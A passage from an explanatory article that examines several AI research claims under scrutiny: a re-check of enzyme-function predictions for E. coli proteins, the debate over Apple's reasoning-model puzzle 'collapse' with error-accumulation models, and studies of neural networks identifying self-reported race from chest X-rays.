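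YciO's real function is still unknown. Unlike TsaC, it has a large positively charged patch that could bind RNA. In many species, its gene also lies near the gene for an enzyme that trims ribosomal RNA, which is part of the cell's protein-building machinery. Both clues suggest that YciO acts on RNA, but neither shows what reaction it might catalyze.

### Checking the other predictions

De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues went on to check 453 of the predictions by hand against protein databases and published experiments.

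| Result of the check | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, but already in UniProt | 136 | 30% |
| Consistent with UniProt, but less precise | 27 | 6% |
| Correct and not yet in UniProt | 3 | 1% |
| Uncertain | 42 | 9% |
| Same EC number repeated across proteins | 126 | 28% |
| Contradicted by published evidence | 119 | 26% |

Of the 136 known functions, 121 had the same EC number in UniProt, and 87% of those numbers were already in the version used to build the training data. These predictions were not discoveries, though repeating a known label is not an error. In fairness, Kim and colleagues had chosen proteins that lacked good experimental evidence, and such proteins can already have a database label. They also counted only 295 of their 390 complete predictions as exclusive to their model.

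A label that appears many times can be correct. *E. coli*, for example, has 29 annotated histidine kinases, which help cells respond to their surroundings. But the model assigned the histidine kinase label to 12 further proteins, none of which resembles any known histidine kinase family. Experiments had already confirmed a different function for eight of them, including FepE, which is involved in iron transport.

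De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues report that most of the 126 repetitions were errors, but they scored all of them as inconsistent with the evidence. The 54% figure combines these with the 119 contradicted predictions, so it may be slightly too high. Even so, only three of the 290 predictions that went beyond UniProt were confirmed successes. This success rate doesn't measure the model's accuracy on proteins in general, because easier methods had failed to explain these proteins.

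### Why good test scores did not carry over

Kim and colleagues removed redundant sequences, but their random split could still put nearly identical enzymes from related species in both the training and test sets. However, they reported that their model beat the baselines on enzymes with low similarity to the training data, so it was not merely matching near-copies.

The ground truth was also not fully independent, because most functions in UniProt are inferred from sequence similarity. A high test score therefore partly measures agreement with earlier computer predictions. If an old program mislabelled a paralog and the new model repeated the mistake, the answer would count as correct.

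Every protein in the test was also an enzyme whose correct label was on the model's list, but some of the unknown *E. coli* proteins are not enzymes, and others may have functions that nobody has described. The model's 2,802 labels covered only about a third of the 8,056 complete EC numbers that existed in July 2023, and it could not predict a function outside its list.

The model could leave proteins unlabeled, and did so for 1,105 of the 1,569. But the team had set its thresholds using only enzymes with a label on the list, so the thresholds had never been tuned to reject proteins without a listed function. Suppose, hypothetically, that 300 of the 1,569 proteins have a listed function, and that the model labels 270 of them correctly and leaves the other 30 blank. If it also labels 15% of the remaining 1,269, that adds about 190 wrong labels. Only 270 of about 460 labels, or 59%, are then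 correct, although the same model might score 97% on a test made up entirely of listed enzymes.

The team might have caught the problem by running the model on *E. coli* proteins known not to be enzymes and counting how many it gave an EC number.

When a sequence offers few useful clues, a model tends to predict labels that were common in its training data, which would explain the histidine kinases. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues looked for signs of this with LIME, a technique that estimates how much each amino acid contributed to a prediction. A few positions, often at known active sites, contributed strongly to correct predictions, while contributions to wrong predictions were close to zero along the whole sequence. These results are averages over groups of proteins, so they do not show that LIME can identify an individual wrong prediction.

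### When a surprising prediction deserves an experiment

YgfF was a reasonable candidate for laboratory testing. Its closest match in the training data had a different label, so the model did not simply copy that label. Nothing known about YgfF ruled out the predicted function, and an independent classification of its family supports it.

YjdM deserves a further experiment. It broke down phosphonoacetate in the test tube, but earlier work suggested that *E. coli* lacks this activity, and in most other species its gene is not near the genes for processing such compounds. A researcher could test whether *E. coli* can use phosphonoacetate as its source of phosphorus, and whether deleting *yjdM* removes that ability.

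The model labelled the protein YjhQ as an enzyme that makes mycothiol, a compound that *E. coli* does not produce. The bacterium also lacks the other enzymes in the pathway. The model gave another protein, YrhB, a function that the enzyme QueD already performs in *E. coli*. If YrhB did the same job, mutants without QueD should have kept some of the activity, but they lack it entirely.

Experiments with mutants can miss a working enzyme because its gene may be switched off under laboratory conditions. But anyone who proposes such a function has to explain the earlier result. For YjhQ and YrhB, the sensible first step was to look up what biologists already knew about them.

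### The response and the attention each paper received

In a later KAIST release about finding gene functions, Gi Bae Kim, the 2023 paper's first author, said that building models that can justify their results biologically "remains a critical challenge". The researchers also called for sharing data from failed experiments. They were commenting on the field in general, not replying to the re-examination.

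Thomas reported that by June 2025 the original paper had about 22,000 views and ranked in the top 5% of research outputs scored by Altmetric, which tracks online attention. She wrote that the critique, *Limitations of Current Machine-Learning Models in Predicting Enzymatic Functions for Uncharacterized Proteins* (2024), would not receive even a fraction of the original's views or citations. She blamed a system that rewards impressive AI results more than checking them. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the original had been out for 19 months in a prominent journal, while the critique had been available for 11 months as a preprint. The journal *G3* published the critique's final version in July 2025.

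### Can newer methods decline to answer?

Some methods can indicate uncertainty, but imperfectly. CLEAN, another model from 2023, assigns an EC number to any sequence, even if the protein is not an enzyme, though it marks its confidence as high, medium or low. DeepECtransformer could leave a protein without an EC number, but a stricter threshold would have removed its correct prediction for YgfF before its wrong one for YciO. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues regard MAPred, a model from 2024, as a step towards programs that evaluate their own predictions. In 2025 they were still calling for uncertainty estimates to become a standard part of the output.

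Recognising that a protein is unfamiliar is also easier than identifying its function. Prabakaran and Bromberg (2025), in *Functional profiling of the sequence stockpile*, knew of no method that could identify a function missing from the existing vocabularies. If a protein's function is truly new, the best a prediction program can do is leave it unlabelled.

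## Reasoning models that "collapsed" on puzzles

People who are sceptical of AI can read too much into a model's failure, just as people in the earlier cases read too much into apparent success. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that leading AI models could solve small logic puzzles but got almost nothing right once the puzzles passed a certain size. They called this a collapse and suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning."

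Some commentators were less cautious. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presented the paper as confirmation that language models can't reason reliably about problems unlike those in their training data. Jeffrey wrote in TechSpot's *AI flunks logic test* that the Apple paper and another study showed models failing in a way "proving they're not reasoning so much as rehashing patterns."

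### What the Apple team tested

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings. The team ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size.

| Puzzle | Task | Size at which accuracy collapsed | Fewest moves needed |
|---|---|---|---|
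| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | About 8 disks | 255 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap red and blue checkers along a line with one empty space | About 4 of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | About 3 pairs | 11 |
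| Blocks World | Restack blocks in a given order | Up to 30 blocks, depending on the model | – |

A program carried out each list of moves in order, and a single illegal move made the whole attempt count as a failure. Ordinary language models matched or beat the reasoning models on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed on large ones.

Two further results made it seem that the difficulty of the puzzles alone did not explain the collapse. As the puzzles grew, the models wrote more reasoning, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, although they had plenty of their allowance left. The team took this as a sign of a fundamental limit. Giving the models an algorithm for the solution also made almost no difference.

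### Impossible puzzles and long answers

Within days, Lawsen (2025) argued in a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the test was at fault. Claude Opus, an AI model, wrote most of the reply.

The most damaging objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. For larger puzzles the Apple team used a boat that held three people, which can't get six or more pairs across safely, so the models scored zero on those puzzles. With six pairs there are only 2¹³ = 8,192 ways to place the 12 people and the boat, so a short program could have checked them all. A known-answer test would also have exposed the mistake, because nobody could have supplied a correct solution for the scoring program to check. The Apple team later restricted its analysis to fewer than six pairs.

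Lawsen also argued that Tower of Hanoi solutions could exceed the models' output limits, but this objection proved weaker. In the first version of the comment, Lawsen assumed that a model would rewrite its whole list of moves at every step, which would exceed a 64,000-token limit at six or seven disks. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. At about ten tokens a move, a single list takes some 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and only 2,550 for eight. In the revised comment, Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit.

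It suggests instead that the models cut their answers short. In one replication posted on Twitter, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long." Stopping early is a problem for automatic scoring, but it can't explain the many answers with a wrong move near the start. The Apple team nevertheless dropped its puzzles with more than 12 disks.

Lawsen then asked several models for a program to solve the 15-disk puzzle, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. He ran only a few trials, and the program is a textbook exercise that a model could have memorised. But the result shows that a model can produce the method for a puzzle whose 32,767 moves it could not list. The Apple team replied that it wanted to test reasoning without tools. That is a reasonable aim, but carrying out thousands of steps is a different skill from finding a solution.

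### How a small error rate produces a collapse

To move the largest of n disks, we must first move the other n − 1 out of the way, then move the largest, then put the others back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

One disk takes one move, two take three, three take seven, and n take 2ⁿ − 1, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

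Before looking for a limit on reasoning, we can try a null model, meaning one in which nothing interesting happens. Suppose that a model gets each move right with probability 0.999, whatever the size of the puzzle, and never corrects a mistake. The chance of a perfect solution is then

0.999^(2ⁿ − 1)

This gives 77% for eight disks, 36% for ten and 2% for twelve. On a graph of accuracy against the number of disks, that looks like a collapse, even though the model is equally accurate on each move of the eight-disk and twelve-disk puzzles.

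Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation round to find the longest task that a model can complete with a given chance of success:

number of steps = ln(chance of success) ÷ ln(accuracy per step)

A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of completing about 693 steps without an error, enough to solve the Tower of Hanoi with nine disks but not ten. At 99.99% accuracy, it can complete about 6,900 steps with the same chance of success, enough for 12 disks. Cutting the error rate to a tenth adds only three disks, and such a small gain would be easy to mistake for a barrier.

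### When all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues had already made a similar argument about abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Counting only completely correct answers can make steady improvement look like an ability that appears late. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right independently. If its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of completely correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

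When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family of models, giving partial credit for nearly right answers, the improvement became much smoother. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough score.

The replies to this argument have some force. Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper that popularised the term "emergent abilities", pointed out that people often need an exact answer. Someone adding up a bill has little use for four correct digits out of five. A smooth score found afterwards also doesn't mean anyone could have predicted when a model would become useful. And partial credit doesn't remove every jump. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's training error fell below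 a threshold, even with continuous scores.

The same replies apply to the puzzles. An answer to the Tower of Hanoi with one illegal move doesn't solve the puzzle, so the Apple team could reasonably score it as a failure. But a score of zero doesn't show that a model no longer knows the method. With ten disks, the models typically made about 100 correct moves before their first mistake.

### The constant-error model also fails

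The Apple team's later reply to its critics gives enough detail to test the null model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If we take "almost perfect" to mean 95%, a constant error rate per move would give 66% with eight disks. Twenty-five attempts are too few to distinguish 95% from 90%, but even 90% would give 42%. The model's accuracy with eight disks was close to zero.

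The mistakes also came too early for a constant error rate to explain. With eight disks, the first wrong move was typically around move 40 or 50. A rate high enough to cause that would have spoiled many of the five-disk solutions too. So the simplest null model explains why some collapse was likely, but not why it was so steep.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a less simple explanation that still doesn't require a failure of reasoning. They propose that small inaccuracies in how a model weighs the earlier text build up as the text gets longer, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers. One is a noise rate, r, and the other is roughly the number of ways in which the output can go wrong. If there are two such ways, the formula reduces to

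accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 ÷ (r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this version with a constant error rate. Both columns start from an assumed 95% with five disks and use the number of moves as the length.

| Disks | Moves | Constant error rate | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 95% | 95% |
| 6 | 63 | 90% | 52% |
| 7 | 127 | 81% | 16% |
| 8 | 255 | 66% | 4% |
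| 10 | 1,023 | 18% | 0.3% |

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini models. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, they numbered ten disks at random, so that a memorised solution would not help, and gave the models a rule for which disk to move at each step. Accuracy still fell sharply as they asked for more moves, and the formula fitted the fall well. A constant, independent error rate did not fit their data. However, a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many declines, so the fit does not prove that noise was the cause. The formula also failed completely to fit one model's results on ordinary addition.

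Sinha and colleagues found another way for errors to multiply. They asked models to keep a running total and planted wrong answers in the earlier text. The more wrong answers they planted, the more new errors the models made. The reasoning models they tested did not show this effect, so it may not explain Apple's results.

### Why the algorithm did not help

The best defence of the Apple paper is that the models failed even when given the algorithm. Following instructions should be easier than working out a solution, so the models should have improved if planning were their only difficulty.

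For the Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that planning was not the main problem. The models had probably seen the algorithm many times in training, and they began long puzzles correctly without being given it. If they failed because they made mistakes carrying out the moves, another copy of the algorithm would not have helped. The result therefore fits an accumulation of errors at least as well as it fits an inability to reason.

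The team repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again saw no improvement. But the algorithm it gave the models for that puzzle was a search procedure, which tries possible moves and backs up when it gets stuck, so a model that followed it would still have had to explore many dead ends.

Language models normally pick each token partly at random. To test whether this caused the failures, the Apple team also ran DeepSeek-R1 without the randomness. The model then solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18% with randomness. Randomness was therefore not the main cause, but a model can still make a slip without it, because the most likely next token may be wrong.

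Chance could explain another of the paper's puzzling observations, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, although it got past move 100 with ten. If each move has a 1% chance of being wrong, the first mistake will fall within the first 50 moves about 40% of the time, so a single early failure means little. If the first mistake came earlier on average over 25 attempts, that would be harder to attribute to chance.

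### Replications and newer models

The most direct replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers asked the model for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and started each new request from where the last one had ended. This kept each answer short, yet the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

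This result suggests that slips in a long list are not the whole explanation. A model that starts from a half-finished puzzle has to work out what comes next, which is harder than reciting a solution from the beginning. The looping looks more like a failure to plan than like a slip, though there were only ten attempts at each size.

River Crossing gave a very different result once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but this requires only a simple routine, since one pair can ferry the others over one pair at a time, in 197 crossings. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

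In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) got much further with the Tower of Hanoi by asking for one move at a time. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning. Each request contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. Both went into the next request. They repeated each request until one answer had come up three more times than any other, discarding answers that were badly formatted or too long. The system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

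If each vote is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, a wrong answer wins by three votes only about once in a billion moves. The chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves is then 99.9%, compared with effectively zero without voting. Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate per move stayed roughly the same as they added disks. But they gave the model the strategy, and voting removed mistakes before those mistakes could affect later moves, so their result doesn't show that the model could have solved the puzzle unaided.

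Voting doesn't work if a model keeps making the same mistake. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), a study from EPFL and Apple, gave models a strategy for Checker Jumping and found that errors were concentrated in a few moves. With 15 checkers of each colour, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got some of these moves wrong more than half the time. The typical mistake on the hardest moves was to write one checker too many in a long row of identical checkers, while OpenAI's o4-mini tended to leave one out. These are ordinary copying errors, but someone who looked only at the final score could easily mistake them for a failure of logic.

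Pushkin and Abbé worked around many of these errors by having the models predict eight moves ahead and combining predictions from neighbouring positions. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle every time with 16 checkers of each colour and 80% of the time with 17, which takes 323 moves. The models in the original study had failed at 24 moves, but they had to produce the whole solution at once, without this strategy.

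Newer models can also complete more steps in a single answer. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could handle 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5's result implies about one error per 10,000 steps. At that rate, a model would solve the 12-disk puzzle about 66% of the time, although a running total is easier because the numbers can be added in any order.

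In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues still reported collapse in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and four other models on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% once puzzles passed a certain size, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

Those falls are evidence that newer models still have trouble with large puzzles, but not that the models have a reasoning threshold. Utsho and colleagues define the threshold as the point where accuracy falls most steeply, and any declining curve has such a point. In the null model with 99.9% accuracy per move, the steepest fall comes between nine and ten disks. They also expect real reasoning to decline gradually and pattern matching to fail abruptly, but under their own formula a constant error rate can produce an abrupt fall. Their published checking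 procedure for Checker Jumping wrongly accepts a jump over a checker of the same colour, which the rules forbid, so it could pass some wrong solutions.

### Which findings survive

The Apple paper's main measurement holds up for the models it tested. When they had to write out a complete Tower of Hanoi solution, they went from reliable to almost useless as a few disks were added, and output limits don't explain the drop. The finding that giving the models the algorithm didn't help also holds up for that puzzle, and Raju and Netrapalli saw a similar decline with a different algorithm. The River Crossing results for six or more pairs do not hold up.

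The drop in reasoning length is harder to judge. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw a similar drop with Gemini, even though each request called for only a few moves, so the prospect of a very long answer can't be the whole cause. But the drop doesn't show that more reasoning would have been useless. To test that, researchers would have to make the models reason for longer and see whether their accuracy improved.

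Of the explanations for the collapse, a basic limit on reasoning has held up worst. The point of failure shifted a lot when researchers changed the model, checked individual moves or divided up the work. The better evidence of weak reasoning comes from the smallest puzzles. River Crossing with three pairs can be solved in 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong by the fourth. A model with 99.9% accuracy per move would get through the first four moves 99.6% of the time, so neither rare slips nor the length of the answer can explain that failure. Not all reasoning models failed this way, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the solvable puzzles that used a two-person boat.

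## Models that identify race from X-rays: a real effect without an agreed cause

In the earlier cases, closer checks removed some or all of the surprise, but in 2021 a team of radiologists and computer scientists posted a result that held up much better. The team had trained neural networks to tell from a chest X-ray whether hospital records listed the patient as Asian, Black or White, and the networks were nearly always right.

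The preprint was *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021). *The Lancet Digital Health* published the final version in May 2022 as *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022). One co-author, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, told The Boston Globe that when her students showed her some of the results, she "actually thought it must be a mistake", according to Boston.com's *AI programs can tell race from X-rays, but scientists don’t know how* (2022).

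### What the models could do

The team used nine collections of images. The three largest (MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and one from Emory University in Atlanta) held about 680,000 chest X-rays of 209,000 patients. The others contained CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of hands and necks.

The team scored the models by the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score for "Black" to the image of a randomly chosen Black patient than to the image of a randomly chosen patient who is not Black.

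| Images | AUC on held-out images from the same collection | AUC on other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.94–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 0.92 | – |
| Hand X-rays | 0.87 or 0.91 | – |
| Mammograms | 0.81 | – |

The article gives two different figures for the hand X-ray test, which involved only about 140 patients. The chest X-ray figures are for Black patients. The lowest result on another collection was 0.91, for Asian patients at Emory.

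The right-hand column matters most because a model trained in Boston and tested in Atlanta can't succeed by recognising patients from its training set or by relying on a quirk of one hospital, like the white bench in the leaf example. But all these patients were in the United States, so the model could still be using signs of a practice that American hospitals share.

Boston.com reported that the programs were over 90% accurate. That figure was about right, although an AUC is not an accuracy. In a follow-up, *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to sort images from Emory by whether the patient was Black or White, and the networks got 96 to 97% right. Always answering "White" would have been right about 56% of the time.

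Radiologists are not known to be able to identify race from X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues based this on what radiologists, including those on their team, generally believe, not on a formal test. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) later tested three board-certified radiologists, who tried to infer age, sex and race from 480 chest X-rays, chosen so that every group was equally represented. They did worse than the model. The comparison was a little unfair, since radiologists aren't trained for this task and the model had learned from labelled examples. It would be interesting to know how radiologists would do after studying a few thousand labelled X-rays.

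### What the labels recorded

The ground truth was patients' self-reported race. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct that combines how people identify themselves with how others see them. They did not measure genetic ancestry, and they note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them.

In MIMIC-CXR, the race label comes from a field in the hospital's admission records. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) assigned each patient the category that appeared most often across their admissions. The 2022 study left out Hispanic patients because the collections recorded them differently, and left out groups such as Native Americans because they were too small to analyse.

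A network trained on these labels can use anything in the image that correlates with the recorded category, whether it comes from body shape, bone, untreated illness, the hospital ward, or the X-ray machine. A high AUC shows that the images contain something associated with the label, but it is not evidence that the association is biological.

### Attempts to explain the result away

Gichoya and colleagues listed factors that might explain how the models identified race and tested many of them in two ways. They gave a model the factor without the image to see how well it could predict race from that alone. They also held the factor roughly constant and tested the image model again.

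| Information given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index (weight relative to height) | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

Body mass index alone was almost useless for predicting race, and the image model still reached 0.92 to 0.99 among patients with a similar body mass index. That rules out overall weight as the main cue, but the model could still be using where the body carries fat, which the index doesn't measure.

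Breast density was no better, and the mammogram model's 0.81 was well above the 0.61 for density and age combined.

To check whether disease explained the result, the team tested the model on chest X-rays with no abnormal findings, and the AUC was still 0.94. The model can't have been recognising the enlarged hearts of a group with more heart disease, for example. But when the researchers trained a model on a set in which every racial group had the same mix of diseases, the AUC was only 0.75, which fits less well with ruling out disease. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding much of it, so the drop may reflect a smaller training set, but the main text doesn't discuss it.

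Bone density was another possible explanation, because Black patients have denser bones on average. Bone is bright on an X-ray, so Gichoya and colleagues cut off the brightest part of the scale, and the AUC stayed at 0.94 to 0.96. The test shows that the model could identify race without the brightest pixels, but they acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible.

They then degraded the images. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels or more. It fell at lower resolutions but remained above chance even at 4 by 4, which is 16 grey squares. Adding noise reduced the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring reduced it to between 0.64 and 0.72.

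Some tests used filtered X-rays. A low-pass filter keeps the broad areas of light and dark, while a high-pass filter keeps fine edges and texture. Models identified race well from either kind of image until the filtering removed too much of the image. The model still identified race when high-pass filtering was so strong that the radiologists on the team could no longer tell the picture was an X-ray.

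The team also couldn't trace the effect to one part of the image. They divided each chest X-ray into nine squares, and in most cases a model trained on a single square did almost as well as one trained on the whole image. Models did better on the area outside the lungs than on the lungs alone, and did best with both.

These results rule out a single local cue, such as a metal marker in the corner of the film, but they are weaker evidence against explanations based on equipment. Exposure settings and processing software affect the whole image, so they would leave this kind of trace, present everywhere and in both coarse and fine detail.

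Gichoya and colleagues considered equipment as an explanation, but models trained on images from a single type of machine or a single hospital could still identify race. The team also argued that in two of the collections all patients had their X-rays taken in the same places and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". That independence was an assumption, and two patients in the same hospital may have very different X-rays if one walks into the radiology department and the other is too ill to leave bed.

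The abstract says that the detection "is not due to proxies or imaging-related surrogate covariates for race". That goes too far, since the tests covered only the factors the team could measure. The discussion says, more cautiously, that a combination of features might be partly responsible and that the team could not find any specific one that explained the performance.

### "Not clear how"

News reports focused on the missing explanation. *These Algorithms Look at X-Rays—and Somehow Detect Your Race* (Simonite, 2021), published in WIRED, reported that the researchers weren't sure which cues the algorithms used. Boston.com wrote that "no one knows how the AI programs do it", and IFLScience ran a similar story. The university's own release, MIT News' *Artificial intelligence predicts patients’ race from their medical images*, called the mechanism "enigmatic", though it also listed most of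 the tests.

Unlike the claim of alternative physics, this was an accurate account of what the researchers knew. But people also say "nobody knows how" about results that nobody has checked properly, whereas this one had held up in tests on several hundred thousand images from different hospitals.

Because the mechanism is unknown, the effect doesn't show that computers have found a hidden physical difference between races, though a reader could easily conclude that it does. The effect could be real and repeatable because hospitals X-ray different groups in different ways. The pattern would then be a genuine finding about medical care, but an artefact if taken as a claim about anatomy.

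### How much does image acquisition explain?

Burns and colleagues tested how well a model could identify race from an X-ray's shades of grey alone. They took 298,827 chest X-rays and kept only the percentage of pixels at each of 255 grey levels, discarding all the structure. Their best model still reached an AUC of 0.77. Both the patient's build and the machine's settings affect these percentages, so we can't tell from this result which was responsible.

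In 2024 William Lotter examined the role of equipment and procedure in a *Nature Communications* article, *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite it as finding that technical settings, such as the view position, contribute heavily to a model's ability to detect race.

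View position is the direction in which the X-rays pass through the patient. People who can stand usually face the detector, and the beam enters through the back. For patients in bed, staff bring a portable machine and the beam enters through the front, which makes the heart look larger. In the MIMIC-CXR data that Kim and colleagues used, 60.5% of the frontal images came from portable machines. If one racial group arrives through the emergency department more often than others, view position will carry some information about race.

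But view position can't do all the work. For a cue with only two values, the AUC is

AUC = 0.5 + (difference between the two groups' shares) ÷ 2

In a hypothetical dataset where 70% of one group and 50% of the other had bedside X-rays, a model that used only this difference would have an AUC of 0.60. To reach 0.97, the shares would have to differ by 94 percentage points. Any explanation based on how the X-rays were taken must therefore involve many cues, or cues that vary much more finely than whether the X-ray was taken at the bedside.

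Burns and colleagues provide the main evidence against a simple equipment explanation. They selected images from one make and model of scanner, with a fixed voltage and a narrow range of exposures. A network given the full images still had an AUC of 0.99, the same as without these controls. They did not control for positioning or hospital protocols. They suggest a study with both planned in advance and kept the same for every patient.

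There is a further reason for caution, which is that cues can be redundant. Suppose that a model's scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and that the averages of the two groups are d standard deviations apart. Then

AUC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose also that an image contains three independent cues, each with d = 1.9. Any one of them alone gives an AUC of 0.91. Together they give d = √(3 × 1.9²) = 3.29, and an AUC of 0.99. If a researcher removes one cue completely, d falls to 2.69 and the AUC to 0.97. So a strong cue can disappear with hardly any effect on the total. The same reasoning weakens several of the 2022 tests, in which the team removed one factor and found that the model still worked.

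The tests that gave a model one factor without the image don't have this problem. On the same scale, the 0.65 for age, sex, disease and body build corresponds to a separation of about 0.5, compared with at least 2.3 for the images. Those factors, as the hospital recorded them, are far too weak to explain the result. An equally thorough test with a full list of acquisition settings would be well worth doing, but nobody seems to have run one.

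Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, tried to describe the cues in words. They trained a network to classify race, with about 75% accuracy, and selected the X-rays of White and Asian patients that it classified with the most confidence. A system of language and vision models then listed differences between the two sets. Many involved medical devices. For example, the White set had more implanted ports for giving drugs with their tips at a particular spot near the heart. Shen and colleagues conclude that non-biological confounders largely drive race prediction.

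That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The list also included overinflated lungs and hernias, which aren't equipment. On the researchers' own benchmark, the system's top answer was right only 47% of the time. Shen and colleagues also didn't test whether the network did worse on images without devices.

Two studies of heart imaging differ on how well networks can identify race. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks could do so from MRI scans with very high accuracy, but that they relied mostly on areas outside the heart. Their cues included an anatomical one, fat under the skin, and a technical one, image artefacts. Accuracy remained high after the researchers removed the heart from the images. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* used ultrasound videos and found that models predicted race much less accurately and did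 poorly at other institutions. It concluded that the models were picking up known confounders.

Models can also identify race from vital signs alone, as *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reported. According to MIT News, they can do so from doctors' notes with every explicit mention of race removed. Scanner settings can't explain those results, but differences in illness and care might.

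How the X-rays are acquired therefore explains part of the effect, but no study has established how much. View position and basic exposure settings probably do not explain all of it. The rest could come from finer details of positioning and processing, medical devices, body composition, or all of these.

### Why it matters for diagnosis

The research began with a worry that a model able to recognise race might use it as a shortcut to a diagnosis, and that nobody looking at the X-ray would notice. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had found that diagnostic models were more likely to wrongly call Black patients healthy.

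A model that doesn't use race can also make unequal errors. Most models give each image a score and report disease if the score passes a cut-off that is the same for everyone. Suppose the cut-off misses 10% of sick patients in one group. If the way staff take the pictures makes another group's lungs look slightly clearer and lowers their scores by 0.3 standard deviations, the same cut-off misses about 16% of that group's sick patients (invented figures again). The model may still rank patients equally well within each group. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), which examined 117 chest X-ray models, attributes the differences between groups to this shared cut-off.

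Researchers disagree about how far diagnostic models use race. In 2024 a team from MIT found that the models best at predicting demographics also had the biggest gaps in diagnostic performance between groups, according to Everyday AI. Kim and colleagues tested the connection more directly, using the internal numbers that nine existing models produce for each X-ray. In six of the models, a simple classifier could identify race from these numbers with an average AUC of 0.83. When the researchers removed the part that varied linearly with race, the AUC for detecting medical findings fell by only 0.0015. Removing the part that varied linearly with heart failure lowered it by 0.018, twelve times as much. Diagnostic AUC differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, and this gap followed how common each finding was in each group.

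This suggests that a model can contain information about race but hardly use it. But the subtraction was incomplete, and a more flexible classifier could still predict race from the adjusted numbers with an AUC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues also tried a method that removes more complicated patterns, and race again mattered much less than heart failure.

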